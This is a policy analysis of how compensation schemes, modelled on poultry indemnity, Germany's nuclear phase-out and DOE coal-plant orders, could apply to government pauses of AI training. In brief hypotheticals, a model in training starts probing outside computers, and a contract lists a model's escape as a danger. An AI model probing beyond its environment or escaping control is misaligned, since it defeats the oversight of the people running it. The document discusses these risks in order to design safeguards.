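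APHIS has responded by adding conditions to the payments. In 2016, after an outbreak that began in 2014, it issued a rule requiring certain farms to have their biosecurity plans (their precautions against infection) audited at least every two years to qualify for payment.

A stricter interim rule, APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), took effect on 31 December 2024. A previously infected commercial farm must now pass an audit before it restocks to qualify for compensation if the new birds are infected. APHIS also requires audits of commercial farms in a buffer zone of at least 7 kilometers around an infected area. Producers who do not make the corrections an auditor recommends cannot claim for later infections in the same outbreak. APHIS also will not pay for birds that a farmer moves into an active infected zone if they catch the virus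 within 14 days after officials lift the local controls.

Farmers can still claim compensation for a first infection, so the rule preserves most of their incentive to report one. It may weaken their incentive to report a second, because a farmer who ignored an auditor's advice and then found sick birds would have less to gain from calling APHIS than before the rule.

The poultry program is better evidence of how compensation affects owners than of how it affects officials. APHIS destroys a flock because tests find the virus, so it has little freedom to order fewer or shorter restrictions when compensation costs rise. A regulator deciding whether to stop a training run would have no equivalent test and would have to rely much more on its own judgment.

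### Germany's nuclear reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government responded by ordering eight older German reactors, none of which had caused the emergency, to shut down for three months. *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, from the industry news service World Nuclear News, criticizes the government for acting without consultation or independent advice on the plants' safety. As in an AI pause, officials stopped a legal activity for a limited time because they feared what it might do.

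The reactors never restarted. In August 2011 an amendment to the nuclear law closed all eight permanently and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022. The owners complained that the three-month stop had been illegal and that the permanent phase-out had deprived them of valuable rights without compensation.

Germany's highest administrative court ruled that the temporary forced closure of RWE's Biblis nuclear plant was unlawful, and World Nuclear News expected the ruling to lead to a claim for considerable damages. RWE and E.ON, another plant owner, both sued over the three-month closure. But the ruling did not itself bring them any money, and the large payment that followed years later was for the nuclear phase-out.

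That payment began with a 2016 judgment by Germany's constitutional court. Seed Daily reports that the court allowed lawmakers to treat Fukushima as a reason to leave nuclear power sooner, but held that the companies had a right to "appropriate" compensation, which the law did not provide. The judges did not set an amount. Media reports put the demands of E.ON, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall at about €20 billion.

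The government then added compensation clauses to the law, but in 2020 the court found them unconstitutional as well. Under those clauses, the companies would not have learned the exact amount until 2023, twelve years after the closures, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government and the companies agreed on about €2.4 billion in 2021, Clean Energy Wire reported. The table lists the amounts and Greentech Media's account of what they covered.

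| Company | Payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Electricity it could no longer sell |
| RWE | €880 million | Unsold electricity and some investments |
| EnBW | €80 million | Investments made when the government renewed licenses in 2010 |
| E.ON (PreussenElektra) | €42.5 million | Investments made when the government renewed licenses in 2010 |

None of the €2.4 billion was for the three-month stop, so the figure is not the price of a temporary shutdown. The companies agreed to withdraw all their pending lawsuits, and Vattenfall also dropped its international arbitration case against Germany.

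The amounts depended partly on whether each company could use its remaining electricity quota at other reactors. Most owners kept some reactors running after 2011 and could use their quotas there. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* lists both of Vattenfall's reactors, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, among the eight that closed immediately. A developer with no other use for its chips would be in Vattenfall's position, while one that could move them to other work would be closer to E.ON's.

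The quotas are also why the temporary stop was worth much less than the permanent closure. If the government had let the reactors restart after three months, the owners could have generated the same electricity later. They would have lost mainly time, like the oil company in *Bass Enterprises* whose oil stayed in the ground. The payments for investments made in 2010 covered a different loss, because the companies had spent that money after the government renewed their licenses and a year before it reversed its policy. In an American case, they would have relied on the investment-backed expectations factor in the Penn Central test.

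Payment seems to have had little influence on the original decision. The 2011 law did not provide adequate compensation, so its drafters probably did not expect to pay this much. Public fear after Fukushima explains the government's speed better than financial calculations do. When the bill arrived, the ministries said that it had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out." Merkel was still chancellor, but the bill came ten years too late to affect her order.

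The settlement was also only about an eighth of what the companies had reportedly demanded. Their rights may have been weak, or their initial demand may have been inflated, but the settlement left that unresolved.

### Power plants that DOE ordered to stay open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Department of Energy to order a power plant to run during an emergency. The losses differ from those of an AI training pause because the order compels activity instead of forbidding it. The plant's owner still sells electricity and can prove the cost of coal, wages and repairs from its accounts, while a paused developer has to estimate the income it would have earned. The orders are still useful evidence of how officials use an emergency power when neither their department nor the Treasury pays.

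National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or extreme heat, and 61 in the last two years. Some recent orders still fit that pattern, including several on DOE's list (2026) that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, requested for a few days at a time. But DOE has also ordered seven plants, six that burn coal and one that burns oil and gas, to stay open after their planned retirement dates.

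The best-known case is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging to close it on 31 May 2025. On 23 May, the US Department of Energy (DOE) ordered the company and the regional grid operator to keep it available for 90 days, citing a possible shortage of electricity that summer. DOE has renewed the order each time it was about to expire. The seventh order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027.

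The best breakdown of the costs comes from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that is fighting the orders in court. In *Unpacking the Cost of 202(c) Orders*, Wannier, Baskin and colleagues (2026) subtract each plant's electricity revenue from its running costs. They found that Campbell cost $290 million to run under the orders in 2025 and earned $155 million, leaving a net cost of $135 million, or about $605,000 a day.

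| Plant | Estimated net cost per day | Who pays, or would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | $605,000 | Customers in 11 states, from Montana to Kentucky |
| Centralia, Washington | $221,000 | Undecided, but the owner has applied to four western grid and power companies |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | $30,000 | Customers of PJM, in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC |
| Culley Unit 2, Indiana | $21,000 | The owner has asked to charge the same 11 states as Campbell |

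The Centralia figure covers only the cost of keeping the plant ready, because the Sierra Club's analysts do not believe it has generated any power under the orders. All these figures come from an opponent of the orders, but the Campbell estimate is close to the owner's. At $605,000 a day, Campbell would have cost about $300 million by 30 September 2026. Consumers Energy expects to seek $303 million for the same period, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure*. In May, the total was about $180 million, according to Rives (2026), *CMS Energy reports $180M in costs for coal plant under DOE emergency*. By September, the Sierra Club put the cost of all seven plants at more than $547 million, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'*.

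DOE pays none of this cost. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, decides how to divide it among customers. At the 2025 rate, another 90-day order for Campbell adds about $54 million to customers' bills. The orders do direct the grid operator to keep costs down, so officials have not ignored the expense entirely.

DOE changed its reasons as it renewed the orders. The first order relied on an assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, that rated the Midwest's risk for summer 2025 as "elevated." The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) points out that the assessment for summer 2026 lowered the rating to "normal," without counting the plants DOE had kept open. By then DOE had begun to argue that the emergency would probably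 continue for years. A department spokesperson said the orders had prevented blackouts and "likely saved hundreds of lives," but offered no evidence.

Consumers Energy, the plant's owner, behaved much as theory predicts for a company that expects payment. It had planned to save its customers $600 million through 2040 by closing Campbell and making other changes to its supply, yet it did not lead the opposition to the orders. Canary Media reports that when the case reached court, the company's lawyer stressed that the ruling should not stop it from recovering its costs from customers. The company has also asked to be reimbursed for the part of the plant's original cost it had not yet written off, which it thinks section 202(c) allows. UA.News reports that owners of affected plants have filed objections, so payment has not stopped all of them from objecting.

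The challenge came mainly from the people who would pay and from environmental groups. Michigan, Illinois and Minnesota asked DOE to reconsider its first order. DOE did not reply by the legal deadline, which counted as a refusal and let them go to court. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously struck the order down. Judge Cornelia Pillard described the emergency power as "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop," according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open*. The judges found that a vague possibility of a shortage was not an emergency, and that states and grid operators could deal with long-term supply.

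By then the first order had been expired for more than a year, and DOE had issued five more. It asked the court to reconsider, and on 13 November it issued the seventh. Environmental groups were "evaluating all legal options," according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). A developer could face the same problem if officials kept renewing a 30-day pause order.

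Customers may still have to pay for the order that the court struck down. FERC had refused to wait for the lawsuits before deciding who should bear Campbell's costs. According to Utility Dive, it said that opponents could still dispute whether particular expenses were reasonable, and could preserve an argument for refunds if the order changed. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) describes cost recovery as unresolved. Consumers Energy is still in a better position than a paused developer would be, because Section 202(c) protects a company that obeyed an order even if a court later sets the order aside, and the company can seek its costs from FERC without proving a taking.

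The fact that customers pay for these orders does not fully explain DOE's actions. DOE did not pay for them before 2025 either, yet it issued fewer than one every two years. The larger change was political. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 he told DOE to stop large power plants from leaving the grid. DOE might have kept Campbell open even if the money had come from its own budget, but it would have had to find about $54 million every 90 days.

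### Did the body that gave the order bear the cost?

| Case | Who gave the order | Who paid | Did the ordering body bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, 1972 to 1988 | EPA | EPA | Yes, unless Congress gave it extra money |
| Pesticides since 1988 | EPA | Sellers, and the Judgment Fund for end users | Mostly no |
| Poultry | Federal and state officials | APHIS | Yes for federal officials, unless emergency funds replaced the money |
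| German reactors | The German government | The German government, for the phase-out | Yes, but ten years later |
| Power plants | DOE | Electricity customers | No |

DOE paid the least and renewed its orders most readily. APHIS paid for the flocks that officials destroyed, and it tightened its rules when the same farms kept making claims. Both results fit the view that officials give more attention to costs in their own budgets. The German government kept its policy after learning it had to pay, but by 2021 the closures were almost complete. The evidence does not show whether paying made EPA slower.

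Four cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when they were not chosen at random. They come from two countries, involve very different dangers, and became known because officials acted. If having to pay discourages officials from imposing restrictions, the clearest examples would be orders they considered and then dropped. Such orders rarely leave a public record, so a search for cases where governments paid will tend to miss them.

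The cases are more useful for testing claims that something always happens. The Campbell orders disprove the claim that a restriction becomes self-limiting whenever somebody compensates the owner. The German case shows that a right to compensation does not guarantee prompt payment, even after a win in the highest court. To show how payment affects officials, researchers would need to follow one agency as its share of the compensation changed while its other powers stayed the same. EPA in 1988 comes closest, but the law that changed its share also changed its other duties.

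## How could a compensation scheme for AI pauses be built?

Congress could build a payment scheme for pause orders largely from rules it has already written for secret inventions, defense contractors, nuclear plants and vaccines. Most of those rules cover claims by injured third parties. The rules for secret inventions instead pay owners for business they lose because of a government order, but few owners have ever collected.

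There seems to be no published proposal to pay AI developers for pauses. The closest is Musser's advice that regulators who want AI companies to disclose trade secrets write a compensation procedure into the law. The pesticide statute in Monsanto required companies to arbitrate the value of their data before going to court, and the Supreme Court accepted that procedure. Musser thinks such a procedure makes judges less likely to strike down a law or to question the arbitrator's figure. The second benefit would matter more for a pause law, because a court that found a pause to be a taking would normally order payment and leave the law in place even without such a procedure.

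### Payment for secret inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. The patent office withholds the patent, and the inventors cannot describe their work to customers. A peacetime order lasts a year, but the agency that requested it can renew it repeatedly. *Patent Secrecy Orders* (Maune, 2012) notes that a few orders have lasted more than forty years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* counts 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024.

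Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for, but 49 in fiscal 2016 applied to private inventors, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Section 183 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code gives these inventors a right to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. Once the patent office has told them that it would grant their patent if not for the order, they can submit a claim to the agency that requested the order. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of the sum it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who violates the order can lose every claim.

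Maune reports that the Defense Department received only 29 claims between 1945 and 1979 and paid nine of them. A more recent payment went to Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who sued in 2014 over an Air Force order. The judge dismissed their constitutional challenge because the government had since lifted its orders, but their money claim survived, and the government settled it for $63,000. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* calls this a rare case of the government paying private inventors.

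The main obstacle is proving a loss. In Constant v. United States, an order kept a vehicle identification system secret for fifteen months, and the inventor said he had lost ground to competitors at a critical time. He recovered nothing, not even what he had spent on getting the order lifted. The judge required "actual damages", and found that the inventor had not built or tested the system before the order ended and that no American market for it had ever developed. A developer with a half-trained model would have the same difficulty, since it could not show what customers would have paid for the finished model.

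Agencies can also delay compensation by leaving claims undecided. An inventor named Linick applied for a patent in February 2002 and received a secrecy order that August. The patent office did not find his application allowable until December 2007, and the Army then gave him no substantive answer on compensation for nearly three years. The government argued that he could not sue because the Army had not finished with his claim. The court disagreed, but in an earlier case another inventor lost because he had waited only nine months before suing.

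Maune proposes a two-year deadline for agencies, an independent board to value inventions, and full payment instead of 75 percent. He is right that the agency should not value a claim against itself. His objection to the 75 percent limit is weaker, because the limit applies only when settlement talks fail, and the inventor can still sue for the balance. If paid quickly, 75 percent would be a useful advance for a startup.

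### Contractors and nuclear operators

Under indemnification, by contrast, the government promises in advance to cover certain losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defense and other agencies make this promise to contractors that do unusually dangerous work. The standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers claims by other people for death, injury or property damage. It also covers damage to the contractor's own property and loss of its use, but not lost profit. Insurance pays first. Only the head of the agency can approve the promise. Agencies must report any use of the law to Congress each year, according to *Environmental Cleanup* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

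This clause would not pay for a pause, because it covers only losses from dangers named in the contract. If an agency hired a developer to train a hazardous model, the contract could list the model's escape as a danger, which would cover victims' claims. The clause's rule on fault is also worth copying, because victims do not suffer for what managers did. Willful misconduct by senior managers ends the cover for the contractor's own property, but outsiders' claims stay covered.

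Nuclear operators have a larger scheme under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what they can owe the public after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and the owners' payments together provide about $15.5 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay anything beyond that. Critics call the cap a subsidy that hides the full cost of nuclear power. Supporters say it gives victims a guaranteed source of money, possibly sooner than ordinary lawsuits would.

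During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This insurance does not cover the operator's own losses. The commission separately requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor, but that does not replace income lost when regulators order a reactor to stop.

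### The swine flu vaccine

In 1976 federal officials expected a swine flu epidemic and planned to vaccinate the whole country. Congress concluded that manufacturers would not take part without protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976) required anyone injured by the vaccine to sue the United States instead of the manufacturer. It let the government recover money from negligent manufacturers, and it barred manufacturers from making any profit on the vaccine.

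Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped in mid-December, when officials found a strong association between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis (Stapleton 1984, ruling on one of the claims in *Gaul v. United States*). By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,000 claims for about $3.16 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, $36,600 in total, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*. Most claims were still pending, so the final bill would be much larger.

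The program shows that Congress can take over a company's liability within weeks when it needs the company's cooperation. It is a poor guide to the cost, because manufacturers also bought $230 million of liability insurance, which officials treated as a production cost. GAO suggested that future arrangements could cost less if the government took on all the liability or if insurers adjusted premiums after seeing the claims.

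### Injunction bonds

A company that asks a federal court to stop a rival's conduct before trial usually has to post a bond. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge sets an amount that would cover the rival's costs and damages if the order turns out to be wrong. If the rival wins the case, it can claim on the bond, generally up to that amount. The federal government does not have to post a bond.

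Congress could apply the same idea to pauses by requiring the agency to set money aside when it orders one. The agency would have to estimate the developer's loss at the start, when it might still choose a narrower order. A lawsuit ends with a judgment that shows whether the early order was right, but a pause may end without a decision about whether the danger was real, so the scheme would need someone to make that decision.

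### Paying computing sites to switch off

In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT pays some large electricity users, including bitcoin mines (warehouses full of computers), to be ready to cut their consumption when supply runs short. A user offers to cut a certain amount of power during particular hours. If ERCOT accepts, it pays for those hours whether or not it needs the cut. Some users can also stop voluntarily when prices spike and sell back power they bought earlier at a lower price.

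A government could buy the same readiness from AI developers. For example, it could pay one cent per chip-hour for a tested ability to stop a training run within an hour. A developer with 100,000 chips would receive about $8.8 million a year and would accept an agreed daily rate as compensation for any stop. Officials would know the price before an emergency, and nobody would need to argue about whether the stop was a taking.

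But a bitcoin mine loses little by stopping for an afternoon and competes with many others for ERCOT's money. There are only a few frontier developers, so they could demand a high price, and the most reckless might refuse to sign. Officials would still need the power to order a pause, so contracts could only supplement a general scheme.

### The developer's loss and its customers' claims

Congress would have to decide separately whether to cover the developer's own loss and whether to cover claims by its customers. Customers' claims would arise mainly from orders that withdraw a finished model, like the one against Fable 5.

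The cheapest way to protect developers from customers' claims is a law saying that a developer does not breach a contract by obeying a pause order. Many contracts already excuse a company when the government stops it from performing, so the law would mainly matter for contracts that don't. Customers would bear their own losses, apart from a refund for service they had not received. Someone who had paid $12,000 for a year and lost 19 days would get back about $625.

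Indemnification would be more generous. The government would pay customers whose claims against the developer succeeded, as it did for people injured by the swine flu vaccine. But vaccine recipients risked their health in a public program, whereas most businesses that lose an AI model can switch to another or wait. Legion, which described its harm as existential, might call that unfair. Even so, judging thousands of small business claims could cost more than paying them. A shield and refunds would therefore be a better starting point, with indemnification only for customers such as hospitals that officials ask to stop using a model immediately. The shield should not cover harm that the model did before the pause.

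### Who should pay

Paying compensation from an agency's own budget makes its officials consider the cost, but it can also discourage justified pauses, as the model of who pays showed. The effect also depends on which agency pays. The Atlantic Council wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to make a written safety finding before the Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict a model. If the bureau paid, CAISI could recommend pauses at no cost to itself. If CAISI paid, one long pause could use up its testing budget, which the Atlantic Council already considers too small.

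The Treasury can always pay compensation, which suits a startup that needs money within weeks. But officials may renew a pause order indefinitely when the money doesn't come from their own agency's budget.

An industry levy would split the cost of a pause among AI companies, much as reactor owners share the cost of a large nuclear accident. If idle chips cost the paused company $36 million and five rivals split that, each would pay $7.2 million. The strongest reason to charge rivals is that they may gain customers from the pause. A levy would also give companies a reason to care about one another's safety. But a rival should not have to pay for an official's mistake, and a small developer could struggle to pay for a large one's pause. Six companies would also spread a loss much less widely than the owners of 95 reactors do. A levy is easier to defend when a pause covers the whole industry,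 though there may then be few unpaused companies left to charge.

A reasonable compromise is for the agency and the Judgment Fund to each pay half. The agency would pay its half from a fund that Congress sets up for this purpose. If that fund ran out, the Judgment Fund would advance the agency's share, so that an empty account would not stop officials from ordering a pause.

### Automatic payment and developers at fault

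Automatic payment is simple because the developer only has to show that it received an order and that its chips stood idle, and nobody has to reveal secret evidence. But automatic payment also compensates a developer whose own recklessness caused the emergency.

If the government compensated developers only for pauses that turned out to be unfounded, developers would still have a reason to be careful. But they would have to wait for the money until someone had judged the danger, which could take years. An agency reviewing its own order would rarely admit a mistake. An independent panel with security clearances could judge more reliably, though it too would sometimes be wrong.

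A scheme could combine the two rules by paying part of the loss automatically and the rest if the panel finds the danger unfounded. Congress would also have to decide when fault cancels payment. Denying payment for any carelessness would invite the kind of false accusation that Ackerman noticed in detention cases. Denying it only for willful misconduct by senior managers, as in the contractor clause, might be too narrow, because an engineer can hide a serious problem from executives. A workable rule would deny payment to a developer that hid a danger, broke a clear safety rule or ignored repeated warnings, and would require the agency to prove it.

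The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to an order against them. It proposes setting review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. Paying a higher rate of compensation to a developer that reported a danger first could also help.

### Rates, free days, caps and speed

Courts award the property's market rent, and a developer with an unusual cluster would prefer that measure because a standard rate might undervalue the cluster. But owners can fare badly when they must prove each loss, as the secrecy cases show. A published daily rate for each type of chip would avoid most disputes over value, though it would need frequent revision. H100 rents rose so much between March and November 2026 that a rate fixed by law in the spring would have been too low by November.

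The rate should apply only to idle chips. The U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials check compliance with an order through audits, on-site inspections and data sent from the company's systems. These checks could also show which chips had moved to other work.

Paying no compensation for the first week would let officials act on a serious warning without first worrying about money, and most developers could absorb a few days' delay. But a startup could miss an investor's deadline, and officials could avoid paying by issuing a series of one-week orders. The unpaid week should therefore apply to each developer only once a year. After that, the rate should rise as the order gets longer, to give officials a stronger reason to end or justify it. The rate should always stay a little below the developer's rent, so that a pause stays unattractive to developers.

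A cap on total compensation would make the cost predictable. But if officials could continue the pause for free after reaching the cap, it would remove the financial restraint on them just when the developer's loss was greatest. The order could instead lapse at the cap unless Congress voted more money. But the largest clusters would reach the cap first, and they may be training the most dangerous models.

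Payments should be weekly and provisional. If officials do not answer a claim in time, it should count as approved, and they could recover any overpayment later.

### Payment for unlawful orders

The Tucker Act covers claims under a statute that requires payment, as well as takings claims. If Congress said that the government "shall pay" for every day a developer obeys a pause order, the developer could sue for the money without proving a taking. The statute should also say that payment is due even if a court later finds that officials had no power to issue the order. It should let the developer ask one court to lift the order while suing for money in another, which current law prevents.

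The usual objection to paying for unauthorized acts is weaker when Congress has set the rate and the cap. Without a clause providing for such payment, a developer can win in court and still not recover its losses. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Defense Department had acted unlawfully when it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk." Such a ruling can remove a label or end an order, but it does not by itself compensate the developer for business lost in the meantime.

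Congress could also let developers sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which normally excludes claims over discretionary decisions. Congress lifted that exclusion in the swine flu statute for claims over what manufacturers and other participants had done. It could do the same for pause orders that officials issued in bad faith.

### One scheme in three pauses

Take the earlier example of 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, with 80 percent of them moved to other work. The remaining 20,000 idle chips cost it $1.2 million a day in rent. Under the scheme, payment would rise in steps:

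| Day of the pause | Share of idle rent paid | Daily payment | Agency's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | None | $0 | $0 |
| 8 to 30 | 50 percent | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 31 to 60 | 75 percent | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| 61 onward | 90 percent | $1,080,000 | $540,000 |

A developer that reported the danger before officials found it would get 90 percent of the rent from the first day. After the pause, a panel would decide whether the danger had been real. If not, the Judgment Fund would pay the rest of the rent. If the developer had hidden a real danger, it would repay everything. The order would lapse once payments reached $100 million, unless Congress approved more money.

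| Pause | Length | Rent lost | Paid during the pause | Settled afterward | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified, developer reported the danger | 20 days | $24.0 million | $21.6 million | Nothing | $21.6 million |
| Justified, officials found the danger | 20 days | $24.0 million | $7.8 million | Nothing | $7.8 million |
| Justified, developer hid the danger | 20 days | $24.0 million | $7.8 million | −$7.8 million | $0 |
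| Mistaken | 45 days | $54.0 million | $27.3 million | +$26.7 million | $54.0 million |
| Malicious | 90 days | $108.0 million | $73.2 million | +$34.8 million | $108.0 million |

In the justified pause, a model in training has started probing outside computers, and the developer needs 20 days to find out why. The developer would be $13.8 million better off reporting the problem than waiting for officials to find it. That may not persuade every developer, because the scheme covers rent but not the costs of idle staff, restarting or a lost lead. A company that expected to hide the problem successfully could still be better off not reporting it.

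In the mistaken pause, officials act on a credible but false report that spies have broken into the cluster. They renew the order on day 30 and drop it on day 45. By then the agency has paid about $13.7 million, and each extra day costs it another $450,000, so its staff have a reason to check the report. The Judgment Fund pays the later $26.7 million because officials who had to find that money themselves might refuse to admit the mistake. However, this also gives officials less reason to avoid the mistake in the first place.

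The scheme works worst for a malicious pause, in which officials invent a danger to help a rival and keep the order going for 90 days. The $108 million payment covers all the developer's rent. But if each month's delay costs the developer $500 million in lost sales, as in the earlier example of a leading model, the payment replaces only about 7 percent of its $1.5 billion loss. The agency spends $36.6 million, which an official determined to help a friend might accept. If nobody stopped the pause, it would reach the $100 million cap on day 115.

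The scheme also has to guard against a favored company that wants to be paused. If the company claimed that all 100,000 chips were idle for 30 days but kept 80,000 of them working, it would collect $69 million against a real loss of $36 million. If it reported honestly, it would collect $13.8 million and lose money. Auditing chip use matters more here than setting the exact compensation rate.

### What payment adds to the Atlantic Council's proposals

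The Atlantic Council's proposals after the Fable 5 order would restrain officials through procedure. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how to distinguish a flaw that a company can patch from a national security emergency, and would create a way to appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials found new evidence.

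These rules cost little and help with things that money does not. In the mistaken pause, requiring new evidence might have ended the order on day 30, saving the developer $18 million in rent and two weeks of delay. In the malicious pause, each day of delay cost the developer about $17 million in sales, so an early court ruling would have been worth far more than any payment in the scheme. A published standard would give the judge something to measure the order against.

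Procedural limits don't cover a developer's losses before the order ends, and a lawful order can be wrong for all 30 days. The Fable 5 order would not have reached a 30-day limit, since the model returned on the nineteenth day. The Atlantic Council argues that an expiry date would have kept that order from becoming an open-ended bargaining chip, and such a date might have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks. But a company losing sales every day can rarely wait 30 days for better terms. The payment scheme would not have changed Anthropic's position much either, since it would have covered half the rent on any idle servers for twelve of the nineteen days, though a startup might have needed that money to avoid giving in.

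Payment helps most when judges and committees cannot test the evidence, because a cost that rises with each renewal puts pressure on the agency even if no one outside it understands the threat. If the written finding also had to state the expected daily payment, the committees would see the cost of a pause alongside the case for it, and could ask why officials had not chosen a narrower order.
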